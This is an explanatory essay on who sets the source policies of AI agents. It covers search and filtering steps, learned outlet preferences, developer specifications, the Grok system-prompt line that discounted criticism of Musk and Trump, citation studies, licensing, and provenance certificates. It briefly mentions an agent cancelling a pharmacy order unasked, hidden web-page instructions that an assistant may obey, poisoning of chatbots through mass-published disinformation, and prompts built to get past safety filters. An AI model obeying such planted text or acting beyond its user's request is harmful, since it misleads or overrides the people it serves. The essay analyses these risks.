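# Who Should Decide Which Information Sources AI Agents May Trust

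## How AI agents find information and where limits on sources are set

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out tasks by searching, reading and using tools, with little step-by-step direction from its user. To answer a factual question, an agent usually searches the web, reads part of what it finds, and writes an answer with a few links. A source here means the provider of a piece of information, such as a publisher, government agency, database or website. A source is different from a claim, since any newspaper, careful or careless, can print both true and false claims. A source policy is any rule or setting that determines which sources an agent may use or how much weight each gets.

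Source policies are becoming less of a specialist concern. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports on a survey of nine countries in which 57% of respondents had seen AI-generated answers in a search engine in the past week. The survey also found that 38% had used generative AI to get information, up from 11% in 2024. Full agents are still rare. In the same survey, 14% of respondents had used one for a real task that week, and 67% had not used one at all. Most of the evidence below therefore comes from chatbots that search the web and answer without taking further action, but agents that do act find information in much the same way.

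### From question to answer

Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, buys ibuprofen for a headache and asks an agent, "Is this medicine safe with my other one?" The combination carries a well-documented risk of bleeding, so the agent has a right answer to find.

The model may not search at all. *Web search tool*, Anthropic's guide for developers using its Claude models, explains that Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information and answers directly when it draws on established facts. Asked about a drug interaction that doctors have known about for decades, Claude might do either. If it answers directly, it relies on what it learned in training, and a list of approved websites has no effect.

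If the agent does search, it writes the query itself, and the wording affects which sources come up. A search for "warfarin ibuprofen interaction" will probably bring up drug references, while "can I take ibuprofen with warfarin" will bring up more forum threads. Developers can also set a source policy in plain English. OpenAI's *Web search*, the equivalent guide for its models, includes a sample prompt that tells the model to prioritise peer-reviewed research, health organisations and regulators.

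The query then runs against an index, the stored record of pages that a search company's crawlers have collected. Publishers can keep their pages out of the index by using a robots.txt file to request that named crawlers stay away. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reports that, among sites with such a file, 60.0% of reputable news sites disallow at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. This difference tilts the available sources toward misinformation, a result that no one designing a source policy chose. The effect on any one answer may be small, because some AI crawlers gather training data and play no part in live search.

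Next, the search engine ranks the matches. An agent that opens only the first five results won't read the thirtieth, though a person could scroll down to it.

Agents search for pages and open them in separate steps, and each step has its own limits. Anthropic explains that in some business versions of Claude's desktop app, searching depends on the company that supplies the model, while fetching a page depends on a network allowlist. A block on one step may not apply to the other. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Server tools*, a filter entry can name one section of a website, but that entry works only for search and never matches a page the agent fetches directly. A developer who blocks a hospital site's patient forum this way hides it from search results but does not stop the agent from opening it.

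The search results are then trimmed before the model reads them. OpenAI offers developers a low, medium or high setting for how much material from the results reaches the model. Newer versions of Anthropic's tool go further by having Claude write and run code that filters the results before they enter its context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. This saves money, and presumably it mostly removes menus and irrelevant paragraphs. But it can also remove the one paragraph about long-term warfarin users from a source that has already been indexed, ranked and fetched.

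Finally, the model writes its answer and chooses what to cite. OpenAI distinguishes between citations, which show only the most relevant references, and the full list of web addresses the model consulted, which is often longer. The choice among the remaining pages isn't neutral either. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found that models have learnt preferences for some named publishers over others. An agent with access to a pharmacy account might also go beyond answering and cancel the order.

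### Four strengths of control

The strictest source policy allows only listed sources, which excludes even good sources that the list's author never heard of. Blocking allows everything except the listed sources. OpenAI's guide illustrates the difference with a medical question about the diabetes drug semaglutide. Its sample code allows five domains, including PubMed (an index of medical papers), the World Health Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration, and also blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. The three blocks are logically redundant, because allowing only five domains already excludes every other site.

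Blocking has the opposite weakness, because a block list has to be updated as new sites appear. OpenAI accepts at most 100 blocked domains per request, and anyone can register a new domain in minutes. Domains on the list can also get through. *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that blocked domains appeared among the consulted sources in 13 of 213 tests. This is one user's complaint about one model, and OpenAI may have fixed the problem since, but an organisation that relies on a block list would want to run the same test.

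Ranking changes the order of sources but leaves them all reachable. This is a mild control for human readers, but if an agent reads only the top of the list, a low enough rank has the same effect as a block and is much harder to prove. Labelling is the weakest control. It leaves the source where it was and adds a note about who runs it or how reliable it is. People can see a label on a search page for themselves, but when an agent does the reading, the label helps them only if the model passes it on.

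All four controls usually act on domains, which correspond only roughly to sources. Allowing PubMed lets in thousands of journals of very uneven quality. Blocking Reddit excludes pharmacists who answer questions there along with users who spread misinformation. The controls also apply in layers. Anthropic lets an organisation set a list for all its requests, and an individual request can narrow that list but not widen it, so the organisation sets the outer limit on what any request can reach.

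### What changes when an agent reads for someone

A person who types the warfarin question into a traditional search engine sees ten links and may notice that a pharmacy chain and a forum disagree. That disagreement is useful, and a single answer that combines the sources can easily leave it out.

Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 4% of respondents across 27 markets always or often click through from a chatbot to the underlying news source, compared with 19% from search. Those percentages cover all respondents, only 9% of whom used chatbots for news. Among those users, the share who click through is 42%, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, which reported on the same research. If respondents described their habits accurately, chatbot users check sources more often than the gap between 4% and 19% suggests. But clicking a citation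 lets them check only the sources that got through, not the ones that a filter removed or the model never opened.

The omission matters more because many people trust the answers. Simon reports that 75% of people who used AI to answer factual questions trusted the answers, though only 21% of users gave greater reliability as a reason for using it. The Reuters Institute reports that a third of those who use chatbots for news ask them to assess how reliable a news source is, so the system that selected the source also rates it.

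When an agent acts on information, people lose one more chance to check it. *AI Agents Need Data Integrity*, a 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer on Schneier on Security, argues that people can sometimes notice when information is wrong, while autonomous systems may miss the warning signs and make the damage worse. For example, a patient who reads a strange claim about warfarin may ring the pharmacist, but if the agent has already changed the order, the patient only finds out afterwards.

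### Why anyone wants limits

The broadest evidence that AI answers handle sources badly comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 EBU members and partner organisations, in 18 countries and 14 languages, put 30 common news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers. In these, the cited page did not support the claim, the answer gave no source, or the attribution was wrong or impossible to check. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%. Gemini raised the overall sourcing figure considerably, with problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

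These numbers need some discounting because the graders worked for the organisations whose material was at stake, and the models are now well over a year old. Between the BBC's two rounds of testing, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% to 37%. EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports that the organisation was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no 2026 successor seems to have appeared, so this series doesn't show how far things have improved.

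Limiting an assistant to approved sources can't ensure that it reads them correctly. The broadcasters began each question by asking the assistants to use their material where possible, yet sourcing still failed in nearly a third of answers. Radio France would be on almost anyone's list of approved sources, but when it asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini treated a satirical Radio France segment as reporting and linked to a video from the *Telegraph*, a British newspaper, that contained none of the segment's material.

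Source limits are better suited to deliberate manipulation. One form is a page with hidden instructions, which an assistant may mistake for commands from its user. Schneier and Ottenheimer class this as a failure of input integrity, meaning the quality and authenticity of what enters a system. The other form is false information published in bulk where AI systems will find it. The best-known case is the Pravda network, and the evidence on it is disputed.

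The network consists of about 150 websites that only republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks misinformation, concluded that the operation is aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, a tactic now known as "LLM (large language model) grooming." Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) describes NewsGuard's reasoning. According to The Decoder, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false stories that the network had spread and reported that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33% of answers.

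Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a very different result. They ran 13 prompts on four chatbots, four times each in Manchester and four times each in Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts or coding scheme, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it.

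They attribute the Pravda citations to data voids, which are topics that reliable sources barely cover, so a search returns whatever is there. The pattern of citations supports this explanation. Five prompts from NewsGuard produced 14 of the Pravda citations, and five prompts written to match very specific Pravda stories produced the other 20. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. A writer at the University of Technology Sydney also retried some of NewsGuard's prompts and found no Pravda links, though UTS (2025) presents this as an anecdote.

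The study with the published method deserves more weight, though it used only 13 English prompts on one day in April 2025. It does not fully exonerate the network, because someone has to fill a data void before a chatbot can repeat what is in it, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that some voids may be artificial. Lawfare describes false narratives that saturate fringe outlets until AI systems pick them up in summaries, which looks like both grooming and a data void. The chatbots also labelled sources poorly. Of the 30 answers that cited a Pravda site without endorsing the claim, only one explicitly flagged the site as a source of disinformation, and about a third treated it as one side of "conflicting reports."

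The two explanations lead to different remedies. Blocking the network solves much of the problem if grooming is the main cause. If voids are the main cause, blocking leaves the agent with nothing on the topic, so the policy also needs a rule for that case, such as telling the user that no reliable source covers the question.

### The question

There is a reasonable case for some limits. The dispute is over who may set an AI agent's source policy, for which people, over which matters, and with what right of appeal.

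Those who could decide which sources an AI agent may trust include the model's developer, the search company, an employer, a regulator and the user. Some proposals would add certifiers, third parties that formally state that a source meets set criteria. This raises the worry that a few bodies would control what most people learn.

Limits on sources differ in whom they affect. A hospital might restrict its own staff's agent to drug references, while a company might apply the same restriction by default to everyone who uses its product. The hospital's staff know who made the rule and can use another tool at home.

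The subject of the question matters at least as much. Medicines regulators are responsible for judging matters such as whether ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin, and few people would object to an agent that gives them priority. No agency has comparable authority on the question "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", which was also included in the broadcasters' test.

A website on a developer's private block list might want to appeal, but it has no ordinary way to find out that it is listed, let alone contest it. The person who asked about the medicine might also want to appeal, but the answer shows which pages the agent cited and not which ones the policy blocked.

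## Who decides today: developers, training data and licensing deals

AI agents favour some sources over others even when no one has certified the sources. Some of these preferences come out of training without anyone planning them. Developers write others into their models' instructions, and licensing deals between AI companies and publishers may add more. A certification scheme should be judged against this mix of influences, because no agent treats all sources alike.

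### Preferences nobody chose

Khan and colleagues measured how much a source's name alone affects what a model selects. They tested twelve models from six developers: OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. In the news experiments, they gave a model two stories with the same content but different outlets' names, and asked which had higher journalistic standards. They controlled for the order of the stories, since models can lean towards whichever option comes first. They tested every pair of outlets and ranked the outlets by how often each was chosen. If names made no difference, each outlet would be chosen in about half of its comparisons. They did the same with research papers under the names of different journals and conferences, and with products from different online shops.

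The larger models had strong preferences, especially about news outlets, and the smaller ones had weaker ones. Models with strong preferences usually ranked sources similarly, perhaps because companies train on much the same web text. This limits how much competition can help users, because someone who dislikes how one assistant ranks newspapers may switch to another and get nearly the same ranking.

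Some of the preferences are sensible. Models chose a paper labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was health and medicine, but only 19% of the time when it was computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images.

Other preferences are hard to defend. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given the organisation's name, but only 53% when given the handle @apfactcheck. Some models favoured news accounts with fewer followers. Models also tended to treat an outlet's age in years differently from its founding date, though the two give the same information. Khan and colleagues warn that impersonators could exploit how models recognise sources by giving a fake account a name similar enough to benefit from the real outlet's reputation.

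The news experiment is limited because, when two stories have the same content, the outlet's name is the only clue to their journalistic standards. A reasonable person would use it too. The results show that models associate names with reputations, but not that a name can outweigh an article's content.

A further experiment came closer to testing that by using real articles from AllSides, a website that sets coverage from the left, centre and right side by side. For each of 3,855 events, a model chose between three articles, one from each side, and explained its choice. The researchers hid the outlets' names in one version, showed them in another and swapped them in three more, so that a right-leaning article might appear under a left-leaning outlet's name. The swaps noticeably changed which articles the models picked. Right-leaning articles were at a disadvantage overall, but models would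 still select them under a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name.

So a model that rarely picks right-leaning articles may be reacting to the outlet more than to the argument. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether such preferences are good or bad. If the right-leaning outlets in the sample had worse accuracy records, some of the preference would be justified, but the experiment didn't measure accuracy.

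In another version, the prompt told the models not to favour any outlet. This had little effect, and at times increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist coverage. Telling a model what to look for worked better in a separate test with Amazon sellers, where an instruction to prioritise price raised the share of cases in which GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest offer from 48.4% to 70%. If news works the same way, users will find it easier to tell an agent what to look for in a source than to stop it from favouring outlets by reputation.

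All twelve models were small or are now old. The two from OpenAI were smaller versions of GPT-4.1, and the rest were mostly small open models. Preferences grew stronger with size in this sample, which is some reason to expect them in the much larger models people use now. But newer models follow instructions better, so they might now ignore the outlet when asked. The code is public, so anyone with access to a current model could repeat the tests.

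An ordinary user is very unlikely to notice these preferences, because they only show up across many comparisons. Asking the model doesn't help much either. When the researchers asked models which sources they preferred, the answers often differed from the models' actual choices between articles.

Developers are in the best position to change the preferences. Two of the models in the study came from the same Llama base model but were trained differently afterwards, and their preferences differed markedly. But developers would struggle to find the cause of a particular preference they wanted to correct. The researchers checked ten collections of training text to see how often each outlet's name appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News appeared often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared less often but ranked high, so a simple count of mentions doesn't explain the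 rankings.

### What developers write down

Developers also make deliberate choices about sources, and some publish them. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It says Claude should treat search results as information to evaluate, should not obey instructions in them, and should show "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites." The passage names no such websites and gives no test for recognising them.

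The vagueness is partly deliberate. Askell and Carlsmith, the document's main authors, explain that Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate good judgement in its models because strict rules fail in situations that nobody foresaw. They accept that this makes behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate. It also means that the owner of a website that gets less weight than it deserves has no published rule to appeal to.

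Developers may have more specific guidance that they haven't published. Askell and Carlsmith say Anthropic might write further guidelines on subjects including how to weight search results by reliability, and that it may use some guidelines mainly in training, "without broad publication." This doesn't show that Anthropic has a private guideline on sources. If it had one, outsiders who repeated the experiments with outlet names could find the resulting preference, but only Anthropic could tell them whether anyone had chosen it.

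On elections, Anthropic is more open about steering people towards particular information. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes efforts to direct people to accurate voting information. The company also analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 5.75% of US conversations in its consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Only about 0.01% involved someone asking whom or what to vote for. People more often asked questions such as where a candidate stood on an issue. The sources an assistant uses to answer those questions can influence how people see a candidate, even if the assistant never recommends one.

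OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values that now organise the document: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. None is specifically about sources, but honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about, which would presumably cover telling a user that the only evidence for a claim is one weak website.

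The Model Spec is clearer about whose instructions prevail. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. A retailer could therefore restrict its shopping assistant to its own product pages, and a customer who wanted independent reviews would have to look elsewhere.

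The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* keeps a developer's instructions private by default, but if they materially change an answer, the model must not apply them quietly in a way that misleads the user. In OpenAI's example, a developer allows only metric units and a user asks how many miles away the sun is. The model should say that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometres. By the same reasoning, the shopping assistant should tell the customer that it can't use outside reviews. But the rule exempts instructions that the developer has explicitly marked as confidential, so a retailer could hide its source policy by labelling it that way.

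Anthropic also lets businesses that deploy Claude give it restrictive instructions, and it tells Claude that users may not see them. In one of Anthropic's examples, an airline tells Claude not to discuss the weather, and Claude should tell customers who ask that it can't. Businesses may not use Claude to withhold information in ways that damage users' interests. That protection is valuable, but it depends on whether Claude can detect what is being withheld. If a filter in the search tool removes a website before the results reach Claude, it may have nothing to disclose.

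### The Grok instructions

In February 2025, users found that the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a model receives along with a user's question. According to Latin Times, the line was in the part of the prompt that dealt with search results.

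Fortune (2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, blamed an employee who had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation." He also said Musk was not involved. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out, and The Decoder (2025) quotes Babuschkin as calling it "obviously not in line with our values."

The company itself gave this explanation. If it is accurate, a single employee changed the source policy for everyone who used Grok's search, and no internal check stopped the change before it went live. Otherwise, someone more senior approved a rule that protected the company's owner from criticism.

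Users could find the rule because xAI had made its prompt public. The Independent notes that some other AI companies keep theirs private, and Babuschkin said xAI's openness was deliberate. The same rule might have lasted much longer in a private prompt. Users would have noticed only that Grok's answers seemed to favor Musk and Trump, which training or search ranking could also have explained.

In July 2025, xAI changed Grok's prompt to make it assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). This instruction was broader than the February one, since it cast doubt on the whole profession rather than excluding sources that made one particular criticism. It is also harder to evaluate, because journalists do have biases and a little caution about their opinions is reasonable. Someone would have to run the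 same questions with and without the line to learn whether Grok had become more careful or had started to discount good reporting.

Publishing the prompt let users see both changes but not reverse them. They could complain, which worked in February, or use another chatbot. A published prompt also doesn't show preferences that come from training or how the search engine ranks its results.

### Which outlets get cited

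The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, studied source preferences by counting the links in answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Google AI Overviews and Perplexity. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, reports that on average 34% of each tool's links to journalism went to a single news brand. The top outlet on each tool had, on average, four times as many links as the next one.

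The *Guardian* was ChatGPT's most common news source, appearing in 58% of its responses, according to *ChatGPT's top news sources revealed*. This isn't directly comparable with the 34% figure, which counts links. Reuters and the *Independent* were the next most common. City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* gives much lower figures for other British outlets, at 4% for the *Telegraph*, 3% for the television channel GB News and 1% for the *Sun*. The BBC did not appear in ChatGPT's or Gemini's answers.

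IPPR's announcement *Revealed* (2026) leads with the finding that ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera and *Marie Claire* than on the BBC. The BBC had chosen to keep its content out of ChatGPT, so the finding is little evidence of how ChatGPT rates the BBC as a source. OpenAI replied that it respects such choices. Perplexity cited the BBC often, even though the BBC blocks its crawlers too. The BBC's decision therefore had very different results on the two services, and a user comparing their answers could not have seen why.

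The BBC wanted control over its work, and OpenAI respected its block. As a result, ChatGPT's users got answers without Britain's most trusted news outlet, though neither party intended this. The BBC could reverse this more easily than OpenAI could, by lifting the block, but it might lose some bargaining power over payment.

### What a licence buys

IPPR attributes the differences between outlets to licensing deals, blocks and unclear rules on how AI companies may use journalism. It also argues that AI companies pay some outlets and that their tools prioritise those outlets. The *Guardian* has licensing agreements with AI companies and dominates ChatGPT's citations, which fits that account.

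The figures can't show how much of the *Guardian*'s lead comes from a licence. Its website is free to read, while the *Telegraph* puts most of its articles behind a paywall, and that alone could account for much of the gap. AI companies also have reason to sign deals with outlets they already expect to cite. A licence evidently doesn't guarantee prominence. The *Sun*'s owner, News Corp, signed a deal with OpenAI in 2024 that covered the paper, yet the *Sun* appeared in only 1% of responses.

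A better test would ask the same tool the same questions before and after a publisher signed a deal, then compare the change with any change for similar publishers that hadn't signed. Even this test would need several rounds, because an AI tool's sourcing can change overnight (IPPR, 2026).

If licences do raise citations, this may happen without anyone having ordered it. A licence can give an AI company reliable access to full articles, and a search system will find more relevant passages in a full article than in a headline and summary. OpenAI has said, in an account of its approach to the Model Spec, that it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. It could keep that commitment in every answer and still favour the publishers it pays, because their work is easier to use.

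Smaller publishers have the most to lose from this. In *The future of news*, a UK House of Lords committee warned that many small outlets may struggle to make money or reach readers if search moves to AI answers, particularly without licensing deals. It also saw a risk that larger outlets would come to depend on a handful of AI companies. These were forecasts, and the IPPR figures neither confirm nor refute them. But AI companies have a clear incentive to favour large publishers, since negotiating with a few of them for a usable supply of news costs far less than negotiating with hundreds of local papers.

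IPPR wants the government to help set up collective licensing, in which many publishers negotiate together. British publishers have taken a smaller step with SPUR, a group founded by the BBC, the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian* and others to develop shared technical standards and a licensing framework. The Reuters Institute notes that SPUR is not a collective licensing body, and its members remain free to make their own deals. A publisher with a strong brand may well prefer to negotiate alone, and its staying out would weaken any collective deal for the rest.

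A local newspaper that never appears in an assistant's answers can check its own robots.txt file for a forgotten block, and it knows whether it has a licence. With some technical help, it could also repeat the outlet-name experiments on any model that developers can access. It can't see a private system prompt, an unpublished training guideline or how a search company ranks its pages, although publishers have fought search engines over ranking for years. The newspaper's readers can't add it to the assistant's sources unless the product lets them set their own.

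## What a certificate can vouch for: identity, origin or reliability

A local newspaper that AI agents overlook might hope a certificate would help, especially if it included a place in a registry, a maintained list of certified sources that agents can consult. How much a certificate should count depends on what the certifier checked. The certifier might have confirmed the newspaper's identity, meaning that the newspaper is the organisation it claims to be, or the origin of an article, meaning that the newspaper published it and no one has altered it since. Or the certifier might be vouching for the newspaper's reliability, meaning that what the newspaper prints is usually right.

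Identity, origin and reliability each need different evidence. To confirm identity, a certifier checks company records to make sure the applicant works there. To prove origin, a newspaper signs each article with a private cryptographic key, and anyone can test the signature with the matching public key. The test fails if even a single character has changed. Neither method shows whether the newspaper is reliable. To judge that, someone has to compare a sample of its past claims with what turned out to be true, or inspect how its journalists work and assume that good practice leads to accurate articles.

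The Journalism Trust Initiative (JTI), started by Reporters Without Borders, assesses how news outlets work. It describes its standard as a machine-readable, certifiable list of criteria for trustworthy journalism. The criteria include disclosing an outlet's editorial mission and owners. Meeting them is indirect evidence of reliability, since an outlet can be open about its owners and still get its facts wrong.

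A source can pass one of these tests and fail the next. The BBC's identity is beyond doubt, but anyone can put a BBC logo on a fake video, and only a signature on the video would prove where it came from. A signature doesn't prove accuracy, however. The operators of the Pravda network could sign every article on their sites, and each signature would prove the article's origin even if the article were false.

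### Two lists already in use

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is the standards body behind Content Credentials, signed records of how someone made and edited a photo, video or document. C2PA (2025) explains in a white paper that a valid credential means the record is well formed, free from tampering and signed by someone traceable to a trust list, but doesn't mean the record is true.

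The C2PA trust list names certificate authorities, organisations that use digital signatures to vouch for who holds a cryptographic key. They do the same for websites. These authorities issue certificates to products such as cameras and editing software. For a product to qualify, its maker must sign a legal agreement with C2PA and submit evidence that the product meets the specification. According to Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), makers vouched for their own products in the initial phase because auditing was complex and the organisers wanted a quick launch.

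A C2PA credential can establish the origin of content without identifying who made it. C2PA's *FAQs* explain that, to protect privacy, the core specification does not attribute content to people or organisations. A photographer in a dangerous place could show that a picture came from a real camera without giving her name.

Each certificate authority sets its own fees. Leo Grove, chief executive of the certificate authority SSL.com, argues that every layer of rigour adds costs that small teams struggle to bear. His post *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates*, which also advertises his company, offers makers of approved products a free basic certificate for a year. The certificate may therefore cost nothing, but the maker still has to build a compliant product and get it through evaluation, which a volunteer who maintains a free photo editor might never manage.

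World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* warns that the absence of C2PA data can count against content, even though C2PA does no fact-checking. Software that rates unsigned photos lower is treating missing information about their origin as a sign that they are unreliable.

Even the statement about origin can be false. In August 2025 Nikon released firmware that let its Z6 III camera sign photos. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how a photographer, Adam Horshack, got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. He encoded the picture in Nikon's raw file format and exploited a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode. Nikon suspended the signing service and revoked the certificates, but the available checking tools did not look for revocations by default, so the picture still passed. C2PA says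 that faking a credential would require breaking current cryptography, but Horshack did not need to break any, because he got the camera to put a genuine signature on a picture it had not taken.

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, adds publishers' identities to this system. It checks who a publisher is, and the publisher then gets a certificate from an authority that IPTC accepts and uses it to sign its content. When it launched its Verified News Publishers List, IPTC (2024) stressed that it was "making no claims about the truth or trustworthiness" of what these publishers put out, and it promised not to revoke certificates for editorial reasons. If a listed broadcaster ran a false story, its signature would remain valid, as it should, because the broadcaster did publish the story.

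The publishers IPTC names from the first phase are the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, Germany's WDR and Deutsche Welle, and the news agency AFP. All are large, and all but AFP are public broadcasters. The application process may explain much of this. Under IPTC's procedure, members of IPTC or the European Broadcasting Union can send a form from an email address already known to belong to a member. Everyone else has to document that the person applying may act for the organisation. Membership isn't required, but IPTC charges companies €1,720 a year for associate membership in 2026 and €5,170 for full voting rights.

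The local newspaper would probably have to wait. Under its December 2024 credential policy, IPTC does not treat applications as "open" and ranks them by internal priorities. One priority is how easily it can prove an applicant's identity, which it concedes may be easier for members. Another is whether the list already serves the applicant's market. In the certificate policy it updated in November 2026, IPTC still says its requirements may be restrictive, to keep numbers manageable during the roll-out.

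IPTC accepts only certificate authorities that confirm an applicant is a real organisation registered in a supported jurisdiction, which seems to rule out a freelance reporter with no company. It also refuses certificates held by a vendor that signs for several organisations, because listing one would make all the vendor's customers verified publishers. This rule is a sound way to protect identity, but it means a small outlet can't simply leave signing to the company that runs its website.

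None of this does much harm while people use the list to spot impostors, since an unlisted newspaper merely lacks that protection. But if an AI developer used the list to decide which news its agent may read, the newspaper would disappear from the agent's answers because of IPTC's roll-out priorities, which are unrelated to its journalism.

### A certificate scheme for AI agents

IPTC and C2PA had mainly human readers and viewers in mind. *Warrant Certificate Authorities (WCA)* (Bondar, 2026) proposes a scheme for agents. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document in the format of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's standards. Bondar submitted it independently in March and named no organisation. It expired on September 2, 2026, and no later version seems to have appeared. No standards body has adopted it, but it describes in unusual detail how agents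 might use certified sources.

Bondar worries about what he calls semantic laundering, in which weakly supported information gains credibility by passing through a trusted tool. An agent might trust a figure because it came from a respected database, even though the figure originated in a retracted study and reached the database through several other services' summaries.

In Bondar's scheme, a root authority, preferably run by a consortium or standards body, certifies domain authorities for fields such as health, law and weather. Each domain authority conducts what he calls an institutional audit of every source that applies, and certifies those that pass. The certificates should last no more than a year, and renewal requires another audit.

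Suppose the agent from the warfarin example wants to consult a drug-interaction database run by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), one of Bondar's own illustrations. The agent sends its question with a random number that it uses only once. The question goes through a checking layer, software that stands between the agent and all outside sources. The layer logs the question, confirms that the database is in the registry and forwards the question. The database then returns its answer with a signature:

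$$\text{signature} = \text{Sign}_{\text{source}}\big(H(\text{question},\ \text{answer},\ \text{time},\ \text{random number},\ \text{agent's ID})\big)$$

H is a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint. Because the signature covers all five items, an attacker can't change the answer, replay an old one or pass off one meant for another agent. If the signature and the certificate are both valid, the layer adds them to the log and passes the answer on.

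How much the agent should trust an answer *r* from source *s* in field *D* then follows from a single rule, where *W* stands for warrant, or justification:

$$W(r) = \begin{cases} W_{\text{institutional}}(s, D) & \text{if the certificate is valid} \\ 0 & \text{if it is invalid or missing} \end{cases}$$

The agent never sees an answer that fails, because the layer must keep rejected data out of its reasoning altogether.

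Bondar recognises that few organisations could adopt all this at once, so he defines four Warrant Attestation Levels (WAL).

| Level | What it requires | Uses for which Bondar sets it as the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| WAL-0 | Nothing, as with most agents today | Exploratory research |
| WAL-1 | A log of sources and answers; signatures are optional | General information |
| WAL-2 | Signed answers from certified sources | Business intelligence |
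| WAL-3 | Signed questions too, a tamper-evident log, and no route to any source except through the checking layer | Medical decision support, legal research, financial trading |

The zero rule can only work from WAL-2 upwards, because below that level sources needn't sign anything. At WAL-3 it would shut out nearly all of today's web. A source would have to create keys, build a service that signs each answer and pass an audit. Even then, the local newspaper couldn't register, because none of the ten fields on Bondar's initial list covers news. Someone would first have to write a specification for a news field.

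Bondar also found that an agent can accidentally certify its own guess. If it can write to a registered database, it can store the guess there, query the database later and get the guess back with a valid signature. His automated check of the design reached this failure in three steps when agents had write access, and found no such failure otherwise. His suggested remedies include giving agents read-only access and requiring review, such as peer review, before anything an agent writes can be treated as warranted. An openly edited encyclopedia would have trouble meeting either condition.

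### Whether it certifies "sources, not content"

The scheme's principle is that authorities should certify sources but not content. Bondar argues that anyone who certifies content must divide it into separate claims, put each claim into a standard form and rate it. At high volume, the rating becomes a formality, and the "certified" label starts to give weak claims undeserved credibility.

The point about volume has some merit, but it draws on research about human reviewers who have stopped really examining what they approve. Software can check every answer without getting tired, though it also makes mistakes. The point about labels is an equally strong objection to Bondar's scheme. An agent that receives a signed answer with a warrant attached will tend to believe it, though no one has checked whether it is right. Bondar says the scheme does not protect against inaccurate sources or against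 collusion between an authority and a source.

Bondar compares his authorities to those that issue web certificates, which confirm a server's identity without judging what is on its pages. A fraudulent shop can therefore get a certificate as easily as a hospital. But Bondar's auditors would have to decide what gives an organisation authority in its field. That is easy for the FDA, because US law makes it responsible for drug safety, but much harder for a patients' group that has spent twenty years collecting reports of side effects. The draft specifies the minimum length of the random number (16 bytes) but gives no criteria for the audit and no method for calculating institutional warrant.

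Removing a source from the registry also involves judgement. An authority can revoke a certificate if someone steals the source's key or the source misrepresents where its data comes from, but also if the source's "institutional standing" has changed or the operator simply decides to. IPTC has ruled out revocation for editorial reasons, and it can do this because its certificates only concern who published something. If Bondar's authorities made the same promise, they would have to keep giving full warrant to a source that had become unreliable.

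The scheme establishes identity and origin carefully, but then has the agent use the result as a measure of reliability. The audit has to justify that use, and it is the least developed part of the draft.

### When the amateur is right

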